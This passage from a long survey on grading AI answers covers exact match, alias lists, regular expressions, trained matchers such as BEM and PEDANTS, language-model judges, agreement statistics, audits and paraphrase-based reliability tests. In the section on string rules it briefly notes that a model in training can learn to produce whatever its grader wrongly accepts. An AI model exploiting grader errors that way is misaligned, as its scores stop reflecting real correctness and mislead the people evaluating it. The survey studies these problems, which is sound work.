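The reference accounts for much of this success. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program can check, agreement was measured against the program's verdicts instead of a person's. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a pi of 0.97 when it had the reference. DeepSeek-V3, which is several hundred times larger, reached 0.98 with the reference but only 0.72 without it.

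Two features of the human study made high agreement easier to reach. First, every question had a single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that could be answered without the multiple-choice options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Second, the human raters and the judge models followed similar written rules. Both had to reject an answer that contained less than the reference and allow numbers to differ by up to 1%. A judge model given different rules could agree with people less even if it interpreted the answers just as accurately.

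Han and colleagues tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions that mostly required looking something up in documents. Three people scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against the reference. The average kappa between pairs of these raters was 0.80. Han and colleagues placed 27 of the judges at or above the human level, and the highest kappa between a judge and the human raters was 0.81.

A judge can agree with people slightly more than they agree with each other, because each person has some unusual opinions and a judge that tends to side with the majority avoids most of them. But little separates Han and colleagues' top two categories. They put a model with a kappa of 0.804 in the higher one, "super-consistent", and a model with 0.806 in the lower one, "human-like", because they compare each judge with a human average that they recalculate for each group of raters.

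### Audits of individual tests

Some test makers now publish a check of their own grader:

- Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciEGQA*, a test of questions about scientific papers, used the majority vote of five language models. People checked 200 answers chosen at random.
- Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade short answers from five tests. Two people each checked 400 answers without seeing its verdicts.
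- Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, a test about small details in crowded images, used exact match first and then Gemini 3.1 Pro for any answer that didn't match. Three reviewers checked all 1,800 answers from six runs of the test.

| Audit | Answers checked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 200, at random | 92.0% (184 of 200) | 0.80 |
| Chauhan and colleagues | 400, half of them accepted by the grader | 98.8% and 96.2% | 0.97 and 0.93 |
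| Chen and colleagues | 1,800, from six complete runs | 96.4% (1,736 of 1,800) | 0.93 |

The VisualNeedle audit is the most informative of the three because Chen and colleagues published the full table of verdicts. The grader and the reviewers disagreed on 64 answers. The grader rejected three answers that the reviewers accepted, and accepted 61 that they rejected. For example, it accepted "A Hello Kitty doll" when the reference was "Cat". We calculate from the table that the grader accepted 6% of the wrong answers and rejected 0.4% of the correct ones.

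Nearly all the errors went in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out. The automatic score over all 1,800 answers was 47.3%, and the human score was 44.1%. For single runs, the human score was 0 to 4.7 points lower than the automatic one. A model's score could therefore be off by several points even though kappa was 0.93.

Chen and colleagues also used the audit to check whether Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured its own answers when grading, and found no clear sign that it did. Its grades agreed with people's 97% and 98% of the time on its own two runs, and between 95% and 97% of the time on the others.

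### Why these figures can't be ranked

The audits don't show that the grader with a kappa of 0.97 is better than the one with 0.80, because the statistics depend on the answers as well as on the grader.

The share of correct answers alone can change kappa a great deal. Take the invented grader again, which rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, and apply it to three sets of answers:

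| Share of answers that are correct | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 7.5% |
| 80% | 94.0% | 0.82 | 7.5% |
| 95% | 94.8% | 0.61 | 7.5% |

The grader is equally good in each row, but agreement rises while kappa falls. When nearly all answers are correct, two raters would agree most of the time by chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa more.

The choice of sample matters for the same reason. Chauhan and colleagues picked equal numbers of answers that the grader had accepted and rejected. This is a sensible way to get enough rejections, but it doesn't reflect the mix in the full tests. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several sources, the grader accepted about 93% of all the answers from the two models in the audit, compared with 50% in the audit sample. One of the two human raters agreed with the grader on 91%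 of the HotpotQA sample, which gave a kappa of 0.82. If agreement stayed at 91% in a sample with the true mix, kappa would be about 0.3. Agreement would probably change too, so this figure is an illustration, not an estimate for the whole test.

When an audit samples answers by the grader's verdict, it can directly measure how many of the sampled rejections were wrong. To estimate what share of all correct answers the grader rejects, the tester has to adjust for how many answers of each kind the full test contains. The same applies to Wei and colleagues' check of 100 SimpleQA verdicts for each grade.

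An audit with many easily graded answers will also show higher agreement than one that concentrates on doubtful cases. On the two mathematics tests in Chauhan and colleagues' audit, the grader's kappa with each person was at least 0.95. On HotpotQA, the two people agreed less with each other, with a kappa of 0.85. In the VisualNeedle audit, the total of 1,800 includes answers identical to the reference, which almost any grader would mark correctly.

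Small audits also leave a lot of uncertainty. SciEGQA's audit found 184 agreements in 200, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95% for the agreement rate. This interval doesn't account for any differences between the tests.

Human-level agreement also varies between studies. A kappa of 0.80 matches the human raters in Han and colleagues' study, who chose among three scores and read longer answers, but is well below the 0.95 that human raters reached in Chauhan and colleagues' audit. To judge whether a grader is as good as a person, we need the human agreement figure for the same answers and instructions.

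### Matching the reference or being right

Human raters also judge different things, so they can disagree without either making a mistake. A rater who sees the reference usually judges whether the candidate matches it, while a rater who looks up the facts judges whether the candidate is true. If a question asks for three European cities and the reference is "Paris, Rome and Madrid", the first rater should reject "Vienna, Oslo and Lisbon" and the second should accept it.

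In most of the studies above, including those by Thakur and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Chauhan and colleagues, raters compared answers with a reference. In EVOUNA, a collection of human verdicts on answers to open questions, raters instead judged whether each answer was factually right.

Chandak and colleagues wanted to measure correctness, but the raters lacked the expert knowledge that many questions required, so they compared answers with the reference instead. The study's filter made this comparison a fair substitute for judging correctness, provided the references were right.

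Without such a filter, high agreement with raters who see the reference shows that the grader recognises a match, but not how many correct answers the reference leaves out. A grader could agree with these raters every time and still reject "Vienna, Oslo and Lisbon". If researchers tested the same grader against people who had looked up the facts, that would count as a false rejection and its kappa would fall.

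### Separating noise from systematic bias

A grader may agree poorly with human raters because it is careless, sometimes too harsh and sometimes too generous, or because it understands every answer but always scores a little lower than people do. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge of the second kind, whose scores are 0.3 points below the human ones on their scale from 0 to 1. Its scores rise and fall with the human scores, so the correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. The harshness lowers kappa but not correlation, and a low kappa alone doesn't show whether the cause is harshness or carelessness.

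If a grader is consistently harsh, the tester can change its instructions or allow for the harshness when reading the scores. Neither will help much if the grader's errors are random, but averaging over many answers will.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a way to tell the two apart. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and their method is a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score. In their main example, people and automatic graders score answers from 1 to 10. The regression assumes that each score reflects a hidden quantity $\phi$, and a set of cut-off points turns $\phi$ into one of the ten scores. The hidden quantity is a sum:

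$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{question}} + \beta_{\text{grader, question}}$$

The first term is an overall average. The grader term measures how generous a particular grader is, the model term how good the model's answers are, and the question term how easy the question is. The last term is an *interaction*, which measures whether a grader is unusually harsh or generous on one question. The same approach works for verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect", with a single cut-off.

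Dubois and colleagues fit the regression with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each term instead of a single estimate. If the whole range for the difference between an automatic grader and a person is below zero, there is good evidence that the automatic grader is harsher. A tester can also decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible. If the whole range falls within those limits, the two graders are equivalent for practical purposes, which is a stronger conclusion than failing to find a difference.

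The results come from simulated data, so they show how the method works, not how real graders behave. In one simulation, two models each answer four questions 25 times, and every grader scores all the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure that Bulian and colleagues used for their raters, is below zero, which on its own would suggest that the graders did not agree at all. The regression shows that the human graders consistently gave higher scores than the automatic ones, while the interactions between graders and questions were small and uncertain. Much of the disagreement therefore came from this constant difference in scoring rather than from any single question.

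The regression can also estimate what agreement would be without that difference. Dubois and colleagues remove the grader term, simulate new scores from the remaining terms, and recompute alpha. If alpha rises a lot, the graders mostly disagreed about how generous to be. If it stays low, they disagreed about which answers were better, which adjusting the scores by a constant won't fix.

With several people and several automatic graders, the regression can estimate each group's average generosity and how far each member departs from it. This shows whether automatic graders are generally harsher than people or one unusual grader accounts for the difference. An interaction term between graders and models can test whether automatic graders favour their own answers. In the simulation of this case, the ranges for the key terms partly overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues concluded that a firm answer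 would need more data.

These estimates describe differences from the human raters, so they depend on the standard those raters applied. The regression can detect a bias only if it includes a term for it. In the invented example with 1,000 answers, an interaction between grader and wording would reveal the problem with paraphrases, but only if someone had labelled how far each answer's wording departed from the reference. Without those labels, the tester would see only that the grader was slightly stricter than the human raters, accepting 78% of the answers compared with their 80%.

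## Correct answers that string rules and trained matchers reject

To count the correct answers that a grader rejects, someone has to look up the facts instead of relying on the reference. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* for 301 questions drawn at random from the 3,610 in NQ-open, a test made of questions that people had typed into Google.

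Twelve systems answered the questions. Ten searched Wikipedia and took or composed an answer from the passages they found. The other two used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and answered without searching for information. One received only the question, and the other also received 64 sample questions with answers.

The systems produced 1,490 different answers, and two of the researchers judged each one with the help of a search engine. They saw the question and the answer, but not which system wrote the answer or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly because the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third person judged those 202, and the majority verdict was final.

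The table gives the percentage of answers that each grader accepted, for six of the twelve systems.

| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
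| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

Human raters scored every system higher than exact match did, by 24 points on average. InstructGPT without examples scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human rating. Giving it 64 examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its human score by only 4. Most of the exact-match gain therefore seems to come from briefer answers, like those in the references, rather than from more correct ones.

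Exact match also put the systems in the wrong order. InstructGPT with examples came eleventh of twelve under exact match but first under human judgment. Its lead over EMDR² and FiD-KD was only 2.7 points, or about eight questions, so the sample is too small to show which system was best, but exact match still ranked InstructGPT far too low.

Kamalloo and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which compares the systems two at a time:

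$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau includes a small correction for ties. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Tau with the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for token F1, 0.70 for BEM, 0.75 for InstructGPT as a judge and 0.79 for GPT-4 as a judge.

The two versions of InstructGPT caused most of the trouble. If we leave them out and recalculate tau from the published scores, exact match reaches about 0.66 and BEM about 0.94. Exact match was therefore tolerable for ranking systems that all gave short answers, and BEM was very good. BEM misjudged InstructGPT partly because it accepted some long answers that contained invented details.

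### What exact match missed

People accepted 493 answers that matched no reference. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| List question with an incomplete reference | 20.6% | "United States Postal Service" as an example of a US government monopoly, which the reference list lacks |
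| More or less precise | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the US flag gained its 50th star |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "Mestizos" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the reference is "K'iche" |
| Same or nearly the same number | Under 1%, by subtraction | "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" |

The differences in wording were often slight. In 11.4% of the 493 cases, one answer had a few extra linking or describing words, as in "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". In another 10.1%, the candidate contained the reference word for word inside an explanation, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995", which a containment check would accept. In 9.3%, the two answers used different forms of a name.

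About half of the rejected answers were therefore paraphrases. Roughly another third came from list questions, ambiguous questions and wrong references. Most of these were different correct answers, but a few were not. For example, "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885" only rewords "between 1881 and 1885", but it falls under list questions because the question asks for two dates.

Answers that differ in precision are harder to classify. "July 4, 1960" gives the same year as "1960" and adds the month and day. "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" can both answer a question about where a football game takes place, but neither is a paraphrase of the other.

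A grader that recognised every paraphrase, but nothing else, would recover only half of the 493. To accept the Postal Service or "Mestizos", a grader needs knowledge that isn't in the reference answer.

### Adding aliases to the reference

One fix is to keep exact match but add more accepted answers. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up each reference in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every alias they found. For "Sun Life Stadium", they added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Dolphins Stadium" and three other names. For TriviaQA, they used the Wikipedia aliases already included in the dataset.

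| Test | References with aliases | Accepted answers per question | Exact match before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 72% | 1.7 → 13.0 | 34.9 → 36.4 |
| TriviaQA | 88% | 1.0 → 14.0 | 49.9 → 54.7 |
| SQuAD | 32% | 1.0 → 5.6 | 18.9 → 19.6 |

The gain was largest on TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are named things. On Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open, the number of accepted answers rose more than sevenfold but the score rose by only 1.5 points. Si and colleagues' system used the same retriever as DPR, and human grading raised DPR's score by 12.9 points in Kamalloo and colleagues' sample. The two studies graded different sets of questions, but aliases clearly recovered only a small part of the shortfall. That fits the 9.3% share for names. Dates, amounts and ordinary phrases rarely have entries in an alias database.

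The added names rarely caused wrong answers to be marked correct. Si and colleagues checked 50 answers per test whose grade had changed from wrong to correct, and found that 48, 47 and 50 of them were correct. Aliases cause errors when the question asks for one particular name. One SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, and the reference is "the people's club". The database lists "Everton F. C." as an alias, so the club's ordinary name also counts as a correct answer.

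### Patterns instead of fixed strings

A reference can also be a pattern, usually written as a *regular expression*, like those that TREC offers. For example, `(Bhimrao Ramji|B. R.) Ambedkar`, in which the vertical bar means "or", matches both forms of the name in the table above. It misses "Babasaheb Ambedkar", a popular name for the same man, because the pattern's author didn't think of it. The shorter pattern `Ambedkar` would match that name, but it would also accept "Ramabai Ambedkar", the name of his wife.

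Kamalloo and colleagues tested pattern matching on CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 questions from the early TREC evaluations with regular expressions as reference answers. Seven of the twelve systems answered the questions, and people judged their 1,872 different answers. The patterns ranked the systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. They were still too strict, scoring the systems 9.9 points lower than people did on average. The gap for exact match on NQ-open was 24 points, but the patterns may not account for all of the improvement, because CuratedTREC also excludes ambiguous and outdated questions.

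A gap of this size can still change a conclusion about progress. LCCmain2002, a system from TREC 2002, scored 88.1% under the patterns, higher than all seven newer systems. Under human judgment, the two versions of InstructGPT scored 1.9 and 2.9 points higher than LCCmain2002. This comparison may favor InstructGPT, since people judged only the newer systems' answers and LCCmain2002 apparently kept its score from the patterns.

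### BEM, a matcher trained on human verdicts

A trained matcher doesn't need a list of spellings. Bulian and colleagues built BEM from BERT, a small language model released in 2018. BEM takes the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer as one line of text and outputs a score. By default, a candidate passes if its score is above 0.5. When a question had several references, Kamalloo and colleagues ran BEM on each and accepted the candidate if it passed against any of them.

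Bulian and colleagues trained BEM on the raters' verdicts on 9,090 pairs of SQuAD answers. On one system's answers, BEM agreed with people 90.7% of the time when given the question and 89.3% without it, so most of its accuracy came from comparing the two answers alone. Adding the passage to the question lowered agreement to 89.5%, possibly because few training examples needed the passage.

BEM scores depend less on the number of references than token F1 scores do. When Bulian and colleagues kept one reference per question instead of an average of three, the score of Luke, one of the strongest systems, fell by 7.7 points under token F1 and 4.1 points under BEM.

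BEM also worked fairly well on questions unlike its training data. Bulian and colleagues checked 300 NQ-open answers that had failed exact match and agreed with BEM on 87% of them. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, BEM cut the 493 false rejections to 217, InstructGPT as a judge cut them to 149, and GPT-4 to 137.

All three graders did nearly as badly as exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong references. Correct answers to list questions were another weak point. Those that BEM still rejected made up 14% of the original 493, and those that each judge rejected made up over 10%. So most of the judges' remaining false rejections were probably answers missing from the reference. We estimate that these causes explain about two thirds of BEM's 217 false rejections. The rest were paraphrases or differences in precision, which a matcher should catch.

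BEM did much worse on ROPES, a reading test about causes and effects. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) judged 1,688 answers from one model. BEM disagreed with their judgments on 702 answers (42%), while token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 disagreed on only 51. BEM's errors were concentrated on pairs such as "more" and "less", or "Wednesday" and "Thursday", which it treated as equivalent. Training only on SQuAD had evidently not taught it to tell such pairs apart.

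### Rules from quiz contests

People who run quiz contests have long had to decide which answers count, and contestants complain when the rulings are inconsistent. Li and colleagues started from the rules of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and of National Academic Quiz Tournaments, a company that supplies school and college contests in the US. They dropped rules that apply only to speech, such as those on pronunciation, and arrived at seven for written answers:

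| Rule | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known aliases count | "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew" | "Department of Mobile Vehicles" for "DMV" |
| Numbers and dates must be exact unless the question allows otherwise | "1945" for "Sep 2, 1945", when the question asks for the year | "18 feet" for "16-20 feet" |
| Less detail is fine if the essentials remain | "Alexander Fleming" for "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" | "The Late Show" for "The Late Late Show with James Corden" |
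| More detail is fine if it contradicts nothing | "August 3, 2009" for "2009" | "beetle and formicidae" for "beetle" |
| Meaning matters more than shared words | "Solar energy from sun" for "Solar radiation from sun" | "group B" for "group A" |
| Irrelevant or inaccurate answers fail | – | "formation of the Premier League" for "first Super Bowl" |
| Other correct answers count | "2022" for "2015, 2017", as years when the Golden State Warriors won the title | – |

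CFMatch was their first grader based on these rules. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) describes the later version. Small statistical classifiers first estimate the question type (who, when, where and so on) and which rule applies. A final classifier then combines these estimates with token F1, precision, recall and the words themselves, and classifies the answer as correct or incorrect. The training data were BEM's 9,090 examples plus others that GPT-4 wrote to illustrate the rules.

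The first step lets PEDANTS judge answers with the same token overlap differently. "Joseph Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5 against the reference "Joe Biden", and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". PEDANTS accepts "Joseph Biden" for a question about who the president is, because the two names are aliases, but rejects "2021" for a question about when Biden became president, because dates must be exact.

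The raters in Kamalloo and colleagues' study were more lenient about dates than the quiz rules, accepting both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for a question that also began with "when". Under the quiz rules, some of the 15% of misses that differed in precision would be correct rejections. So the number of false rejections depends partly on how much precision the rater expects.

PEDANTS graded 10,000 answers in one minute on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120 at the time. PEDANTS ranked all the models in the same order as people did on four of the six tests where Li and colleagues compared rankings.

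But a grader this small stores very few facts. If its training data didn't include "chilly", it can't recognize the word as a synonym for "cold" and counts shared words instead. It also can't reliably apply the last rule, because "2015, 2017" doesn't show that the Warriors won again in 2022.

Li and colleagues tested CFMatch on 371 disputed responses from *Jeopardy!*, many of which the judges had first ruled wrong and later accepted. CFMatch matched the final ruling on 36% of them, or 38% when aliases such as "Eros" for "Cupid" were added. The final ruling was "correct" for 68% of the responses, so a program that accepted every response would have matched more of the rulings than CFMatch did.

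### Why string rules are still in use

Despite these results, exact match remains common. Of 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models, Li and colleagues counted 12 that graded them with exact match or token F1. *SMILE* (Kendre, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes exact match or containment as the typical way to compute accuracy on such tests.

In 2026, string rules are a standard choice for training *search agents*, models that run several searches before they answer. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Program Retrievals*, trained agents on two sets of questions and reported exact match on seven sets. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) gives partial credit. An exact match gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets its token F1 if that is at least 0.3, and 0 otherwise.

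Cost is one reason developers settle for weaker graders. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested every saved version of their model on 51,713 questions. Grading one version with GPT-4 would take 12 hours and cost about $620 at the speed and price Li and colleagues reported, while exact match would take about 15 seconds. Judges have become cheaper since then, but Kendre and colleagues still name both cost and delay as reasons for using weaker graders.

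String rules also grade the same answer the same way every time, and they are hard to exploit. This matters in training, where a model can learn to produce whatever its grader wrongly accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that rule-based graders err mostly by rejecting correct answers. By contrast, *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes a search agent trained with a language model as the judge, calls the judge's reward noisy.

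Training can reduce the problem with wording too. Rewarding exact matches can lead a model to adopt the short form of the references, much as InstructGPT did after 64 examples. The model can't adapt in the same way to correct answers missing from the references. Exact match may also give a weak model too little to learn from, since almost all its answers score zero. Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards for training a 0.8-billion-parameter model, and exact match alone produced the worst results, even when they scored the trained models by exact match.

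Exact match is nearly useless for long answers, so *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) reports it only for short ones. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) still uses the name "exact match", but passes a paragraph if it contains a short form of the reference. The stated aim is to allow comparison with earlier work on short answers, but scores under this looser rule aren't comparable with scores under the original.

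Because exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer, testers can also keep its acceptances and send only the rejected answers to a judge, as VisualNeedle does. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Boudin and colleagues, 2025) recommends this after comparing graders with human verdicts on 1,288 answers to reading questions. The correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best judge. Both string rules rejected "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)" where the reference was "EPA".

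The figure of 0.22 probably makes exact match look worse than it was. None of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B in the human-checked sample matched its reference exactly, sometimes because of a difference as small as "93.5%" for "93.5". On the full tests, between 34% and 61% of the same model's answers matched. A tester could accept those and pay for a judge only on the rest. The saving would be much smaller for Mixtral 8x7B, another model in the study, because at most 14% of its answers matched on any of the four tests.

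## Tests that reword an answer and grade it again

Random samples of answers contain few correct paraphrases, so testers who want to know how a grader handles them can make their own by rewording answers that it has already marked. The full experiment has six steps:

1. Take an answer that the grader has marked. Say the question asks when the Statue of Liberty was dedicated, the reference is "1886", and the grader has accepted "It was dedicated in 1886".
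2. Reword it, for example as "The dedication took place in 1886".
3. Ask people whether the new version still means the same.
4. Give the new version to the grader, with the same question, reference and prompt.
5. Give the grader the original answer again, word for word.
6. Compare how often the verdict changed in step 4 with how often it changed in step 5.

Suppose a tester grades 500 answers, then grades each one again in two forms, reworded and unchanged. The verdict changes for 40 of the reworded answers (8%) and 15 of the unchanged ones (3%). Rewording accounts for about 5 of the 8 percentage points, because roughly 3% of the verdicts would have changed anyway.

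These tests compare the verdict on each answer with the verdict on its reworded version. The question, the reference and the facts stay the same, so a changed verdict can't come from a harder question. The tester doesn't need to know whether the original verdict was right, so the test measures only consistency. A grader that accepts everything never changes a verdict, so the tester should also make some edits that change the meaning and check that the grader detects them.

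It also helps to count the changes in each direction, because opposite changes cancel out in the average score.

### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

The human check in step 3 matters most when the grader is good. If 5 of 100 rewordings accidentally change the meaning, a perfect grader will change its verdict on those five, and its measured failure rate will be 5%.

Software testers call this kind of experiment metamorphic testing. They change an input in a known way and check whether the output changes or stays the same, as expected. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a high rate of false alarms from such tests. One of the two usual causes was an edit that changed the input too much for the expected result to hold.

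Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, describe a system that generates tests for language-model judges. They count a test case as valid only if it meets three conditions:

- The type of edit and its expected effect suit what the judge is supposed to measure.
- The new text really makes that edit.
- The expected effect holds for this particular text.

A reworded short answer may not deserve the same grade as the original. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the foundations of early literacy, requires its judges to allow differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing but never to accept a synonym, so a judge that rejects one is following its instructions. A model that writes paraphrases may also add or drop a detail. Even a usually harmless swap can make an answer wrong, as when the correct answer is Everton's nickname and the rewording gives the club's ordinary name.

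Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report a mistake of this kind in their own work. *JudgeSense* tests whether judges give the same verdict when their instructions are reworded. In an earlier version, which they withdrew, one reworded instruction reversed the meaning of the answer labels, which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword test questions and asked three experts in AI to rate how faithful the paraphrases were, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The experts' ratings were identical about 90% of the time. Their average weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.78. GPT-4o then rated the paraphrases too, and its ratings matched the experts' rounded average 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68.

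These figures mainly show that people and GPT-4o can tell a bad paraphrase from a good one. About 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5, so Romanou and colleagues added deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to represent the low end of the scale. These weigh heavily in this version of kappa. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the experts' was only 0.45, though paraphrases that are nearly all good are hard to rank.

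In a separate check, experts and GPT-5 looked for questions that could no longer be answered reliably because of typos, deleted words, or wrongly split or merged words. GPT-5 found five in 2,400, so Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% kept their crucial information. But the experts disagreed with one another on about 11% of their own, smaller sample, which couldn't happen if they had flagged problems as rarely as GPT-5 did. They evidently flagged more, so a model's check can't fully replace a human one.

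### Verdicts that change without any rewording

Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so some verdicts change even when the tester changes nothing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured this by having GPT-4o mini choose repeatedly between the same two responses. Its choice flipped at rates from 0% to 46% across the ten questions listed.

Random variation also produces failures that don't recur. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports the results of rerunning 99,099 failed tests nine times each. In 38% of these tests, the language model failed at most five of the ten runs, counting the original.

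Bellibatlu and colleagues show why a tester has to subtract this variation. They compare how often a judge gives the same verdict twice when its instructions are reworded and when they are identical. Their test covers 880 items and 25 judges. The table shows results for two of the judges on one task, rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Same rating, reworded instructions | Same rating, identical instructions | Difference |
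|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.8% | 100.0% | −33.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, in one of two set-ups | 62.8% | 63.0% | −0.2 points |

The repeats show that rewording the instructions changed Llama's ratings, while DeepSeek's changed just as often when the wording stayed the same. Without the repeats, the two models would look about equally sensitive to wording. Wording may still affect DeepSeek's ratings, because random variation in such an inconsistent judge can hide a real effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion when a judge's repeated ratings agree less than 90% of the time.

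Among the results they did interpret, rewording the instructions reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 points for coherence ratings and 5.7 points for yes/no verdicts on whether a statement was true. On the yes/no task, which is closer to grading an answer as correct or incorrect, agreement fell by 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These results come from rewording the instructions, so they don't show what happens when the answer is reworded.

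A tester can add another control by rewording a part of the text that shouldn't affect the verdict. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this in a task where judges look for the step at which a recorded run went wrong. In 285 records, DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded the reasoning at the faulty step and, in a control version, at the step before it. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 61.1% of the original records, 62.5% of those with the faulty step reworded and 59.3% of the controls. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 58.6%, 58.9% and 58.2%.

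Rewording the faulty step did not detectably change either judge's accuracy, but the 95% intervals include a loss of 2 to 3 points. The judges were also wrong on about 40% of the original records. Finding a faulty step is also quite different from comparing an answer with a reference.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool, built at the US research organisation RAND, for testing judges. They used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on four benchmarks. On three of these, the tool reworded responses, changed their layout with blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, and lengthened or shortened them.

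PERSUADE contains school essays, which the judges scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses to potentially harmful requests, and the judges mostly gave yes/no verdicts. On the fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, the tool edited records of AI agents at work to make them violate or meet the grading criteria, so that part of the study did not test paraphrase.

GPT-4o mini wrote the altered responses, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and a person reviewed them and found nothing to correct on these three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of responses that received the expected score, averaged over the four judges.

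| Change to the response | PERSUADE essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| New layout (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Unchanged | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges were generally most consistent under paraphrase and less consistent when the layout changed. The results on the essays and HarmBench support this, but on FORTRESS the judges did better with every layout change than with paraphrase. The paper also contradicts itself about its lowest paraphrase score, 40%. The text attributes this score to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the essays, but the detailed results list it under FORTRESS and give 50% as the lowest paraphrase score on the essays.

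The last row of the table is the control, with identical text. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score less often when the text was unchanged than when it was reworded, so the 40% miss rate after rewording is not evidence that rewording caused the misses. On HarmBench the two figures are close. The judges did clearly worse with paraphrases only on FORTRESS, where the gap was about 26 points.

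Even the essay result depends on how we count errors. Gemini's scores were off by an average of 1.2 points for reworded essays and 0.4 for unchanged ones. GPT-4o's were off by an average of 0.6 points for reworded essays and 0.9 for unchanged ones.

The samples are too small to settle this. Dev and colleagues selected about ten responses from each of these benchmarks, so a single response can change a judge's score by about ten percentage points. Even a judge that passed all ten tests could have a true failure rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

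The judges also applied rubrics, which are written grading criteria, instead of comparing each response with a reference answer. When judges grade writing, a paraphrase may deserve a different score. For example, a model that rewords a twelve-year-old's essay may improve its grammar and vocabulary, so a judge that raises the score isn't necessarily wrong. Style shouldn't matter in the same way when a judge checks an answer against a reference such as "1886".

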